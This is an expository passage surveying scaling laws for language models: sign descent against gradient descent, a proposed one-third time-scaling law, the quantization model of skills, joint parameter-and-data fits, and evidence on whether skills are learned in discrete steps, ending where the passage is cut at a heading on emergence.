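In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) solved the case of a language model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The model uses a table of weights for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens and a squared-error loss. They assume that the frequency of the $k$-th most common token falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that the same holds for the tokens that follow each one.

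For $\alpha$ above zero, gradient descent gives $\alpha_S = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$ regardless of the size of the vocabulary, just as the quantization model does. Under Zipf's law the power law disappears. The share of the initial reducible error that remains after $S$ steps is about

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2S}{\ln d},$$

so each tenfold increase in training removes the same amount of error, and a larger vocabulary makes that amount smaller. With 32,000 tokens, removing 90 per cent of the error would take about 5,700 steps. Sign descent would need about 210, because its requirement grows only as $\sqrt d$. Kunstner and Bach found good agreement with these formulas on web text with a vocabulary of that size.

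In this model each weight has its own parameter, so frequent tokens do not interfere with rare ones. Under sign descent, a weight near its correct value keeps overshooting by a fraction of the step size. A larger vocabulary has more such weights, so training needs smaller steps to keep the total error down. The same $\sqrt d$ applies when frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law, so gradient descent is better for $\alpha$ above zero and a large enough vocabulary. For a fixed vocabulary and a long run, the error under sign descent falls roughly as $S^{-2}$, and the frequencies affect only the constant factor.

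Kunstner and Bach compute every gradient on the whole dataset, so even the rarest token influences every step. In single-pass training on small batches, a rare token contributes to the gradient only when the batch contains it.

### Limits from rare examples and noise

The Domino exponent is higher than $\alpha_D$, so at constant batch size the coverage bound rules it out in the long run. The first $n$ skills take $nt_0$ steps, during which the network sees $Bnt_0p_n$ examples of the $n$-th. That number shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$ and reaches the threshold $\tau$ at

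$$n = \left(\frac{Bt_0}{\tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose each skill takes 100 steps and 800 examples to learn, and $\alpha = 0.4$. The network could keep up the Domino pace for only about 60 skills with batches of 128 examples, but for about 18 million with the batches of 20,000 used for the parity puzzles. An experiment with large batches could therefore show a Domino exponent over its whole range.

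Even when every example is informative about every skill, gradient noise takes back much of the gain from sign updates. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, studied a single pass over fresh examples with noise-free labels. Their sign updates do not shrink as the loss falls, so training speeds up relative to gradient descent by a factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$. If the loss would fall as $S^{-x}$ under gradient descent, it now falls as

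$$S^{-2x/(2-x)}.$$

For $x = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the new exponent is $2\alpha/(\alpha+2)$. But the fixed step size creates an error floor, proportional to the square of the learning rate, that more training does not lower. Choosing the best constant learning rate for each training length balances this floor against the faster descent, and the formula then gives exactly $S^{-x}$ again. Kim and colleagues show that holding the learning rate constant and then decaying it can do better for some combinations of data and target.

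With noisy labels, the data exponent does not change either. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that when the noise in a gradient is much larger than its mean, the gradient's sign matches the mean's only slightly more than half the time. The average update is then proportional to the mean divided by the noise. The mean for a mode is proportional to its variance $\lambda_k$ and the noise to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so the mode's learning speed is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. A mode with a tenth of the variance takes about three times as long to learn, compared with ten times under gradient descent. However, the model also retains the effects of past noise for longer, which requires a lower learning rate.

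For modes that match quanta, the two effects cancel, and gradient descent and sign descent both reach the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ in a single pass with constant batch size. Sign descent has an advantage only if batches grow. It can use batches proportional to $\sqrt D$ without worsening its data exponent, so it needs only about $\sqrt D$ steps, whereas gradient descent would lose data efficiency. This agrees with the coverage bound, which loosens as batches grow.

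| Optimizer and setting | $\alpha_S$ | Value for $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, as in the quantization model | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.286 |
| Domino model | $\alpha$ | 0.400 |
| Sign descent, no label noise, before the error floor | $2\alpha/(\alpha+2)$ | 0.333 |
| Sign descent, noisy labels, constant batch size | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.286 |
| Sign descent, noisy labels, batches growing as $\sqrt D$ | $2\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.571 |

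An optimizer can also make the two exponents equal where they would otherwise differ. In Lin and colleagues' example, repeated passes of gradient descent raised the exponent from 0.25 to 0.33. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 0.33 for a single pass of sign descent. Classical statistics shows that no method can achieve a better exponent. A finding of $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$ could therefore mean only that the optimizer reached, in one pass, the best exponent possible for the data.

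Language-model experiments provide little evidence for choosing between these results. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted separate laws for AdamW, a common version of Adam, and for Muon, which applies a counterpart of the sign operation to whole weight matrices. The exponent in training tokens was 0.28 for AdamW and 0.21 for Muon. But the fits put the irreducible loss at 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, even though it represents the unpredictability of text, which cannot depend on the optimizer. Errors in that constant distort the fitted exponents.

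### How softmax and cross-entropy produce an exponent of one third

All the power laws so far, apart from the late stage of sign descent on a fixed vocabulary, come from a power law in the data. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the last layer of a language model instead. That layer gives every candidate token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so that token $i$ with logit $y_i$ has probability $e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must give it a much higher logit than all the others. Next-token distributions are often peaked, meaning that one token is far more likely than the rest.

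Consider a model that already ranks the candidates correctly but is too unsure, so that it only needs to scale up its logits. Let $z$ be their scale, and let the two leading candidates in some context be $zg$ apart. If the top candidate is almost certainly right and we ignore the others, the loss in that context is $\ln(1+e^{-zg})$. This is negligible unless the gap $g$ is smaller than about $1/z$, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from close calls. If gaps near zero are neither absent nor unusually common, the share of contexts that are close calls is proportional to $1/z$, and

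$$L - L_\infty \propto \frac1z, \qquad -\frac{dL}{dz} \propto \frac{1}{z^2}.$$

The gradient shrinks faster than the loss. Let $\Lambda$ be the integrated learning rate (the learning rate summed over training steps), which is proportional to $S$ if the learning rate is constant. Under gradient descent,

$$\frac{dz}{d\Lambda} \propto \frac{1}{z^2}, \qquad z \propto \Lambda^{1/3}, \qquad L - L_\infty \propto \Lambda^{-1/3}.$$

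Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation does not use skill frequencies. The law holds while the model's distributions are peaked but much less peaked than the true ones. The loss falls exponentially instead near the end of learning, or if the true distributions are flat.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a single layer with 32 inputs and 128 output classes, trained to imitate a second layer with fixed weights. With peaked targets, the loss fell with an exponent of one third, even when they gave the inputs or the target weights a power-law spectrum. When they removed the softmax and trained the same layer with squared error, the loss curve depended on the spectrum. Equal variances gave exponential decay, and a power law with $\alpha = 1$ gave an exponent near 0.5, the value of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. A small classifier of handwritten digits, trained with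 softmax and cross-entropy, had an exponent of 0.35.

The comparison with squared error is convincing evidence that the loss function can override the data's spectrum. It is less informative about quanta, because a layer with 32 inputs has no long tail of rare skills and each example carries information about every weight. In a large language model, unlearned skills and close calls might both contribute to the loss. If their contributions add, the one that falls more slowly eventually determines the exponent. For $\alpha$ below one half, that would be the unlearned skills.

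The derivation also assumes that Adam behaves on average like gradient descent. Under pure sign descent, the logits would grow at a constant rate and the loss would fall as $1/\Lambda$. Liu and colleagues suggest that Adam zigzags around the path of gradient descent, which fits their experiments, but they leave explaining why to future work. The one-third law therefore depends on both the loss function and the optimizer.

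### From Pythia checkpoints to a general law

Liu and colleagues looked for the law in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. They evaluated four models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on two million tokens of web text. After the first few checkpoints, the reducible loss followed a power law in $\Lambda$ with an exponent close to one third. The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided once the researchers subtracted a constant for each model. A single line explained 98 per cent of the variation when they plotted the loss against $\Lambda$, and 93 per cent when they plotted it against the number of steps. Three OLMo 2 models gave similar exponents.

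The spread of the Pythia models' logits grew with an exponent near one third at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate, which does not fit the simple derivation. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights instead of their size. They saw the same in their small model when they added weight decay, but they have not derived the exponent for that case.

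Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the law to dataset size. In a single pass with constant batch size and learning rate, $\Lambda$ is proportional to the number of training tokens $D$, so the loss falls as $D^{-1/3}$. They combine this with two earlier results, that the loss has a part inversely proportional to a network's width and another inversely proportional to its depth. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the square of the width times the depth. If both grow in proportion, each is proportional to $N^{1/3}$, so that

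$$L = \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}} + L_\infty.$$

In this view the data and the architecture change the constants $c_D$ and $c_N$ but not the exponents.

Liu and Gore fitted the law to three families of models with the exponents fixed, then checked which exponents would fit the same points best if allowed to vary.

| Models | Points left out | Free exponent in training time or tokens | Free exponent in parameters |
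|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | First one or two checkpoints of each model | 0.31 to 0.37 | Not fitted |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 with the fewest tokens | 0.34 ± 0.01 | Not fitted (width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20) |
| Farseer | 80 of 404 with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents in time and tokens are close to one third in all three families, but the parameter exponent for Farseer is more than three standard errors below the theory's prediction. The choice of points also favours the theory somewhat. Liu and Gore left out points because the law describes only well-trained models. For Chinchilla and Farseer, they chose how many to leave out by minimising the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents, which tends to discard points that disagree with those exponents. Other researchers have fitted different exponents to the same Pythia and Chinchilla models.

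Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification, and say the Pythia evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for time. They also allow that data-dependent theories, such as Cagnetta and colleagues', may describe an early stage of training, when predictions are still fairly flat.

Batch size complicates the conversion from $\Lambda$ to $D$. Liu and Gore note that developers tend to use larger batches for larger datasets and to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as $D^{0.4}$, then $\Lambda$ would grow as $D^{0.8}$, and an exponent of one third in $\Lambda$ would become 0.27 in tokens and 0.44 in steps.

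### Limited by steps or by unique data?

Liu and Gore conclude that the number of steps, rather than the amount of unique data, may limit pretraining. They argue that the loss falls slowly because gradients vanish, and that it follows a power law in tokens only because each additional step uses new text. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it might lower the loss as much as new text would.

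Chai and Xiong's repetition experiments support this for at most the first few passes. The one-third law does not describe how loss depends on dataset size once a network has exhausted its dataset. It therefore predicts $\alpha_S$ but not $\alpha_D$, even though its formula contains a $D$.

Any theory must predict equal exponents in tokens and steps for single-pass training at constant batch size and learning rate, so matching slopes in such a run don't favor either the one-third law or the quantization model. The quantization model can also produce an exponent of one third, since $\alpha/(\alpha+1) = 1/3$ when $\alpha = 1/2$, but it would then predict an $\alpha_N$ of one half, whereas Liu and Gore predict one third.

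## What exponents do language models show?

In the quantization model, a measurement of $\alpha_N$ fixes the other two exponents:

$$\alpha_D = \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N+1},$$

which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. Several groups have fitted exponents to language models, so one can compare their numbers with this formula. The comparison is harder than it looks because the studies mean different things by "data" and treat the irreducible loss differently.

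### Measured exponents beside the prediction

Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent is for unique tokens, while the Chinchilla exponents of 2022 come from a single pass over the text. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the Chinchilla losses from the published figures and refitted the same formula. Michaud and colleagues took their own measurements from the Pythia checkpoints, fitting $\alpha_N$ to six model sizes and $\alpha_S$ to the training curves. They left out a seventh model, the largest, which did not fit the line for $\alpha_N$.

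More recent studies again vary the number of unique tokens. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, making as many passes over the data as helped. (This is a different group from the one that analyzed sign descent.) Xu and colleagues did the same with 100 to 400 million tokens.

| Study | $\alpha_N$ | Predicted $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ | Measured exponent | Resource behind the measured exponent | Fitted floor |
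|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 | Unique tokens | None |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Single-pass tokens | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla refit, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 | Single-pass tokens | 1.82 |
| Pythia, Michaud and colleagues, 2023 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 | Steps | None reported |
| Pythia, Liu and Gore, 2026 | Not fitted | None | 0.31 to 0.37 | Integrated learning rate | One per model |
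| Farseer, Liu and Gore, 2026 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 | Single-pass tokens | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 1.02, at 200 million tokens | None | 0.23 to 0.24 | Unique tokens | 1.89 to 1.96 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026, Chinchilla formula | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | Unique tokens | 2.11 |

The measured exponent is above the prediction in four of the six rows that allow a comparison and below it in the other two. In three rows it exceeds $\alpha_N$, which the basic model rules out.

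Michaud and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023 with exponents from many earlier studies. In one of these, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of the points had $\alpha_D$ below $\alpha_N$, as the model requires. The Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to the model's prediction than to $\alpha_D = \alpha_N$, which several rival theories imply. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model". The later refit removed the support from Chinchilla, since its $\alpha_D$ of 0.37 is far from the predicted 0.26 and close to its $\alpha_N$ of 0.35.

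The quantization model could match the refit's exponents if rarer quanta need more parameters. If the number of parameters needed for the $k$th quantum grows as $k^c$, $\alpha_N$ falls to $\alpha/(1+c)$ without changing the other exponents. A data exponent of 0.37 implies an $\alpha$ of 0.59, and $c = 0.68$ would then bring $\alpha_N$ down to 0.35. The hundredth quantum would need about 23 times as many parameters as the first. Kaplan's exponents would require a $c$ of 0.38. Nobody has measured $c$, so a mismatch between $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ is evidence against the assumption that all quanta need equal capacity before it is evidence against quanta themselves. The equality of $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ is a cleaner test because it does not depend on $c$.

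Only Kaplan and colleagues measured both of those exponents. Their step exponent was 0.76, eight times their data exponent. The two fits treat the loss floor differently, so this gap doesn't necessarily contradict the predicted equality.

### How a floor turns 0.05 into one third

If the loss is $L = L_\infty + cX^{-a}$, its steepness on a log-log plot before any subtraction is

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln X} = a\,\frac{L-L_\infty}{L}.$$

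A plain power law fitted to the raw loss therefore gives the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. When that share is 15 per cent, a true exponent of one third gives a fitted exponent of 0.05.

Suppose that the floor is 1.7 nats, that the reducible loss is 0.6 nats at the start, and that $a$ is one third.

| Amount of training | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.300 | 0.600 |
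| 10 | 1.978 | 0.278 |
| 100 | 1.829 | 0.129 |

A straight line through the logarithms of the first and last losses has a slope of 0.050. It misses the middle loss by 0.07 nats, so precise measurements over a wide range would show the curvature. Over a single factor of ten, the line would appear to fit.

One can find the exponent without knowing the floor, because the floor cancels out of the differences between losses. The loss drops by 0.322 nats over the first tenfold increase and by 0.149 over the next. The ratio of these drops is 0.464, or $10^{-1/3}$, so the exponent is 1/3. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the last loss were 0.02 nats higher, the calculation would give an exponent of 0.40 and a floor of 1.76. If it were 0.02 lower, the exponent would be 0.28 and the floor 1.62. Errors of about 1 per cent in one loss therefore give exponents that span the whole range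 between the original Chinchilla data exponent and the refit.

This largely accounts for the two sets of Pythia exponents in the table. For each model, Liu and Gore subtracted the loss at which training would level off, while Michaud and colleagues report no subtraction. Michaud and colleagues' slopes of 0.037 to 0.06 are what an exponent of one third would produce if 11 to 18 per cent of the loss lay above that level. The horizontal axes also differ, since one group counted steps and the other summed the learning rate. Neither set of exponents is mistaken, because the smaller ones describe how quickly the total loss falls and the larger ones how quickly it approaches an estimated level.

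Kaplan's step exponent is of the second kind. It comes from the formula

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{6.5\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2100}{S_{\min}}\right)^{0.76},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps that training would take with very large batches. The formula has no irreducible loss, but for any one model the parameter term acts as a floor. With a billion parameters that term is 2.35 nats. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps the total loss falls from 2.65 to 2.40, which is a raw slope of 0.043, inside the range that Michaud and colleagues found for Pythia. Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095, by contrast, is a raw slope with nothing subtracted. Comparing it with 0.76 reveals nothing about whether $\alpha_D$ equals $\alpha_S$.

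Ignoring the floor also weakens the test of $\alpha_D$ against $\alpha_N$. With an $\alpha_N$ of 0.076, the quantization model predicts an $\alpha_D$ only 7 per cent lower, a gap few experiments could detect. If a fifth of the loss were reducible, the true $\alpha_N$ would be 0.38 and the predicted gap 28 per cent. But the floor does not on its own explain why Kaplan's $\alpha_D$ is larger than his $\alpha_N$. At a given loss, it shrinks both measured slopes by the same factor, so it could reverse their order only if the two series of models covered different ranges of loss.

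### Scaling on a fixed stock of text

Kim and colleagues began with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. With conventional settings, more passes or more parameters eventually made the test loss rise, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million even after they had tuned the number of passes. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. The loss then fell steadily with size, following

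$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

with $N$ in billions. They take 3.43 as the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on this dataset.

They repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law to the four limits. They did the same for the conventional recipe, using its best losses, and for a third recipe that averages the predictions of many separately trained models. The three recipes had best losses of 3.75, 3.43 and 3.17 at 200 million tokens, but their data exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, with floors between 1.89 and 1.96.

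According to Kim and colleagues, the conventional recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best one, and the similar exponents imply that this factor would stay about the same for larger datasets. In the quantization model, that would mean a fivefold reduction in the example threshold $\tau$. The result fits the idea that $\alpha_D$ depends on the text and not on the training method. It is not strong evidence, because each data law has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four points, and Kim and colleagues expect these fits to be noisy. The extrapolated limits also moved by up to 0.02 nats when they changed the random seed.

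The coverage bound also implies that $\alpha_S$ cannot stay above $\alpha_D$ at constant batch size, yet the single-pass exponents for Chinchilla and Farseer, 0.28 to 0.37, are all higher than the $\alpha_D$ estimate of 0.24. Differences in corpora, model families and loss floors could easily produce a discrepancy of this size, so comparing $\alpha_D$ from one study with $\alpha_S$ from another is unlikely to be informative.

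The parameter exponent of 1.02 is three times Chinchilla's 0.34 and needs a different explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models help more when training makes better use of the data. But $\alpha_N$ is defined for networks with plenty of data, and here data were the main limit. Interpreting the exponent in that case requires a formula that combines the limits from data and model size.

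### A joint law for parameters and data

In the original quantization model, the number of quanta learned is the lower of two caps, one from parameters and one from data:

$$n = \min\left\{\frac{N}{C},\; \left(\frac{D}{\tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}\right\}.$$

Equivalently, $1/n$ is the larger of two terms, one proportional to $1/N$ and the other to $D^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$. Xu and colleagues replace the larger term by the sum of the two, which smooths the corner where one limit takes over from the other. Since the reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the result is what they call the Quanta law:

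$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{D^{1/(\alpha+1)}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If either resource is unlimited, this reduces to the original power law in the other. Where the two caps are equal, the network learns half as many quanta as either would allow alone. Nothing in the theory requires exactly half, so they add a constant $\rho$ that sets how sharp the corner is:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{D^{\rho/(\alpha+1)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

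They call this version SoftQ. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives back the Quanta law, and a very large $\rho$ gives back the hard minimum.

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and data, so going from one dataset to a larger one lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. That cannot be right when data are scarce and training repeats them, because a large model has the capacity to learn more from the extra text than a small one. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of unique text, and found that larger models benefited more from additional text. According to their fitted SoftQ law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla law gives 0.35 for both.

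They compared four laws on these 20 combinations, on the five with 400 million tokens after fitting the laws to only the other 15, and on the losses Kim and colleagues published for their strongly regularized models. The errors below are root-mean-square, in nats.

| Law | Adjustable constants | All 20 combinations | Five held-out combinations | Losses from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
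| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and still halves Chinchilla's error. SoftQ's error is about as small as can be expected. For the largest model on 100 million tokens, a single run reached 3.340 and the average over five seeds was 3.347, so part of the remaining error is probably random variation between seeds.

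Muennighoff and colleagues designed their law for repeated data. It converts parameters and tokens into smaller "effective" amounts and puts these into the Chinchilla formula, so it still adds separate terms for parameters and data. On the new losses, its repetition constant was so low that unlimited passes would increase the effective data by only 2.4 per cent, compared with a factor of about 16 in the original work. This is probably because Xu and colleagues first fitted the Chinchilla constants to models that had already made the best number of passes, which left almost no gain to attribute to repetition. Kim and colleagues also point out that the law assumes extra passes never raise the loss, although they do with ordinary weight decay.

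The joint law also offers an explanation of the exponent of 1.02. For a large network on a small dataset, the data term dominates the bracket, and expanding around it gives

$$L(N,D) \approx L(\infty,D) + \text{constant}\times N^{-\rho}.$$

The exponent in $N$ is then $\rho$, and $\alpha$ affects only the constant. Under the Quanta law, $\rho$ would be exactly 1. What looks like an unusually high $\alpha_N$ may thus reflect how sharply one limit gives way to the other. The agreement is only rough, since fitting SoftQ to all the losses from Kim and colleagues gives a $\rho$ of 1.45. The models that Xu and colleagues trained with the additional masking loss provide a related hint. They fitted a separate power law in $N$ at each dataset size and found an exponent of 0.82 with 100 million tokens and about 0.50 with 200 to 400 million. An additive law would have the same exponent at every size.

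### The same losses, different exponents

On the 20 combinations, SoftQ gives an $\alpha$ of 0.143, and therefore a data exponent of 0.125. That is less than half the exponent that the Chinchilla formula gives for the same losses. The table lists the exponents for unique data that different formulas give for each set of experiments.

| Losses | Formula | Data exponent | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
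| Xu and colleagues, all 20 | Chinchilla | 0.29 | 2.11 |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 without the largest dataset | Chinchilla | 0.19 | 1.63 |
| Xu and colleagues, all 20 | Quanta | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Xu and colleagues, all 20 | SoftQ | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 without the largest dataset | SoftQ | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Kim and colleagues | Power law through the four limits | 0.23 to 0.24 | 1.89 to 1.96 |
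| Kim and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.46 | 2.66 |
| Kim and colleagues | Quanta | 0.33 | 2.32 |
| Kim and colleagues | SoftQ | 0.37 | 2.44 |

Within each set of losses, a higher floor goes with a higher exponent, as in the worked example. SoftQ fits both sets well, but with a data exponent of 0.125 for one and 0.37 for the other. Both groups took their text from the same collection of web pages, and their architectures and learning-rate schedules hardly differ enough to triple an exponent that supposedly reflects the text. More likely, a fourfold or eightfold range of dataset sizes is too narrow to separate the exponent from the floor.

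A floor of 0.31 is also hard to believe, because it would mean that an ideal model could give the correct next token of web text a geometric mean probability of 74 per cent. SoftQ is still good for interpolation, which is what Xu and colleagues mainly use it for. For an infinitely large model trained on 400 million unique tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of 2.83, and the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 20 losses predicts 2.81. For 400 billion tokens, they predict 1.37 and 2.20. The experiments don't show which of these two is closer, and this is the range in which the exponent matters.

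### What the joint fits leave open

SoftQ's success supports the quantization model to some extent. In the model, parameters and data affect the loss through a shared quantity, and formulas built that way predict better than formulas that add two separate terms. But the Quanta law and SoftQ both assume the relation $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, so fitting them to data cannot test it.

The laws become easier to compare when written as members of one family:

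$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \left(A\,N^{-\alpha_N/p} + B\,D^{-\alpha_D/p}\right)^{p}.$$

Chinchilla sets $p$ to 1 and fits $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ independently. The Quanta law sets $p$ to $\alpha$ and SoftQ lets it vary, but both tie $\alpha_D$ to $\alpha_N$. Testing that relation would require fitting $p$ and both exponents freely, for a total of six constants. The 20 losses constrain even five constants only loosely, so the fit would probably not show whether the relation holds.

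Kaplan and colleagues came close to this test in 2020, when they fitted a formula of the same family with no floor, with $p$ equal to $\alpha_D$, and with both exponents free. They found 0.076 for parameters and 0.103 for data, which is the opposite order from the one the quantization model predicts. The result is hard to weigh because the formula had no floor and regularization was weaker at the time, but it shows that coupling parameters and data in a formula is not by itself evidence for quanta.

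The Chinchilla fits to the two newer sets of losses point the other way. Both exponents are free in these fits, and $\alpha_D$ is well below $\alpha_N$ in each case (0.29 against 0.52, and 0.46 against 1.16). This may be weak evidence, since the formula fits those losses badly and scarce data inflates its parameter exponent.

None of these joint laws includes the number of training steps. Xu and colleagues trained each model size for a single pass, but only over 100 million tokens. The largest model reached a loss of 5.30 nats, compared with 3.34 after 16 passes with tuned settings, so a single pass was far from exhausting this small dataset. A slope cannot be estimated from one dataset size, so there is no $\alpha_S$ to compare with their $\alpha_D$.

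Their tuning gives a clue about how the two exponents are related. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best number of passes was 16 with 100 or 200 million tokens and 32 with 300 or 400 million. If the benefit of repetition kept growing as a power of dataset size, $\alpha_D$ would have to be larger than $\alpha_S$. But the search only tried powers of two, and the best number of passes differs from the amount of fresh data those passes replace. Logarithmic growth with dataset size, which Yan and colleagues observed, would fit these few values equally well and leave the exponents equal in the limit.

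### Loss over calendar time

A scaling exponent describes how loss falls as a resource grows, but developers and outside observers often want to know how fast loss falls each year. If the resource grows by a factor $G$ each year and nothing else changes, the reducible loss is multiplied by $G^{-a}$ each year, where $a$ is the exponent. A faster decline could come from a larger exponent, faster growth of the resource, or a better training recipe that lowers the constant multiplying the power law.

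Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year. With a data exponent of 0.235, a year's growth lowers the reducible loss by only 0.7 per cent. Switching from the conventional recipe to their best one, which is worth 5.17 times as much data, lowers the reducible loss by 32 per cent, as much as about 56 years of growth in web text. On a plot of loss against date, the switch would look like a sharp break in the trend, even though the data exponent is practically the same for both recipes. To detect a change in the exponent itself, one would have to train models on several amounts of data with each recipe and compare the slopes.

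## Do language models learn skills in discrete steps, and can the steps be forecast?

Scaling exponents cannot show whether networks learn in discrete steps, because gradual learning can produce the same exponents. The evidence has to come from individual predictions and tasks. If the steps are real, the quantization model suggests a way to forecast them, since a skill's frequency in the training text would largely determine when a network learns it.

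### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of test text. The losses did not cluster around two values, as they do on parity puzzles, where a network has either solved a puzzle or not. Losses close to zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability between 3 and 0.1 per cent.

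Sharp drops were the exception on individual tokens, and the quantization model explains the gradual curves by calling those tokens polygenic. No single curve can refute this explanation, but it can be tested by comparing curves across tokens. A quantum that helps with one token should help with others too, so the loss on all of them should change at the same time when a network learns it.

The sharp curves are also open to doubt, because only one model was trained at each size and a sudden drop could be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggested repeating the runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix a network's initial parameters and other chance elements of training) to see whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly. When Michaud later checked across seeds, many of the sharp drops softened, as he describes in the essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026).

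### Why an average over seeds can mislead

Loss averaged over seeds can fall smoothly even when individual runs learn a skill suddenly. Suppose that five of ten runs have learned a skill and have a loss of 0.1 nats on some token, while the other five have a loss of 3.1. The mean is 1.6, a loss that no run has. If the share of runs with the skill rises gradually with model size, the mean falls gradually, even though each run either has the skill or lacks it. Detecting steps therefore requires looking at the distribution of losses across runs.

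In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 runs at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the mean accuracy and the share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy rose more gradually. The one real threshold was at three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Almost no run succeeded below it, and a successful group appeared as soon as the network reached it. Most runs still failed at that size, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

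The same pattern appears over the course of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test was to continue a sequence of numbers from earlier in the prompt. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Successful runs learned the task at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so each jump took less than one per cent of the training run.

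Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a cause of the jumps. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the earlier network mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Some improvement was guaranteed because they had picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt, but it did not have to be that large. The experiments used only small models and elementary tasks.

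These results support the claim that skills are learned in discrete steps, but not the claim that they are learned in a fixed order. In the quantization model, a network of a given size, trained for a given time, has learned the first $n$ quanta and no others, but in these experiments two runs that differ only in their seed can have different skills. The prediction that $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$ could still hold, as it does when learning is gradual, if the chance that a run has learned a quantum depends only on $Dp_k$ when data are limiting and only on $Sp_k$ when steps are limiting.

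The effect of model size is harder to explain with the quantization model, in which the number of parameters determines how many quanta a network can hold, not how fast it learns them. The evidence on this effect is mixed. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not help predict when models form induction heads, which perform tasks like continuing a repeated sequence. But their smallest model had 50 million parameters, so size may matter mainly below that.

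### The dispute over emergence

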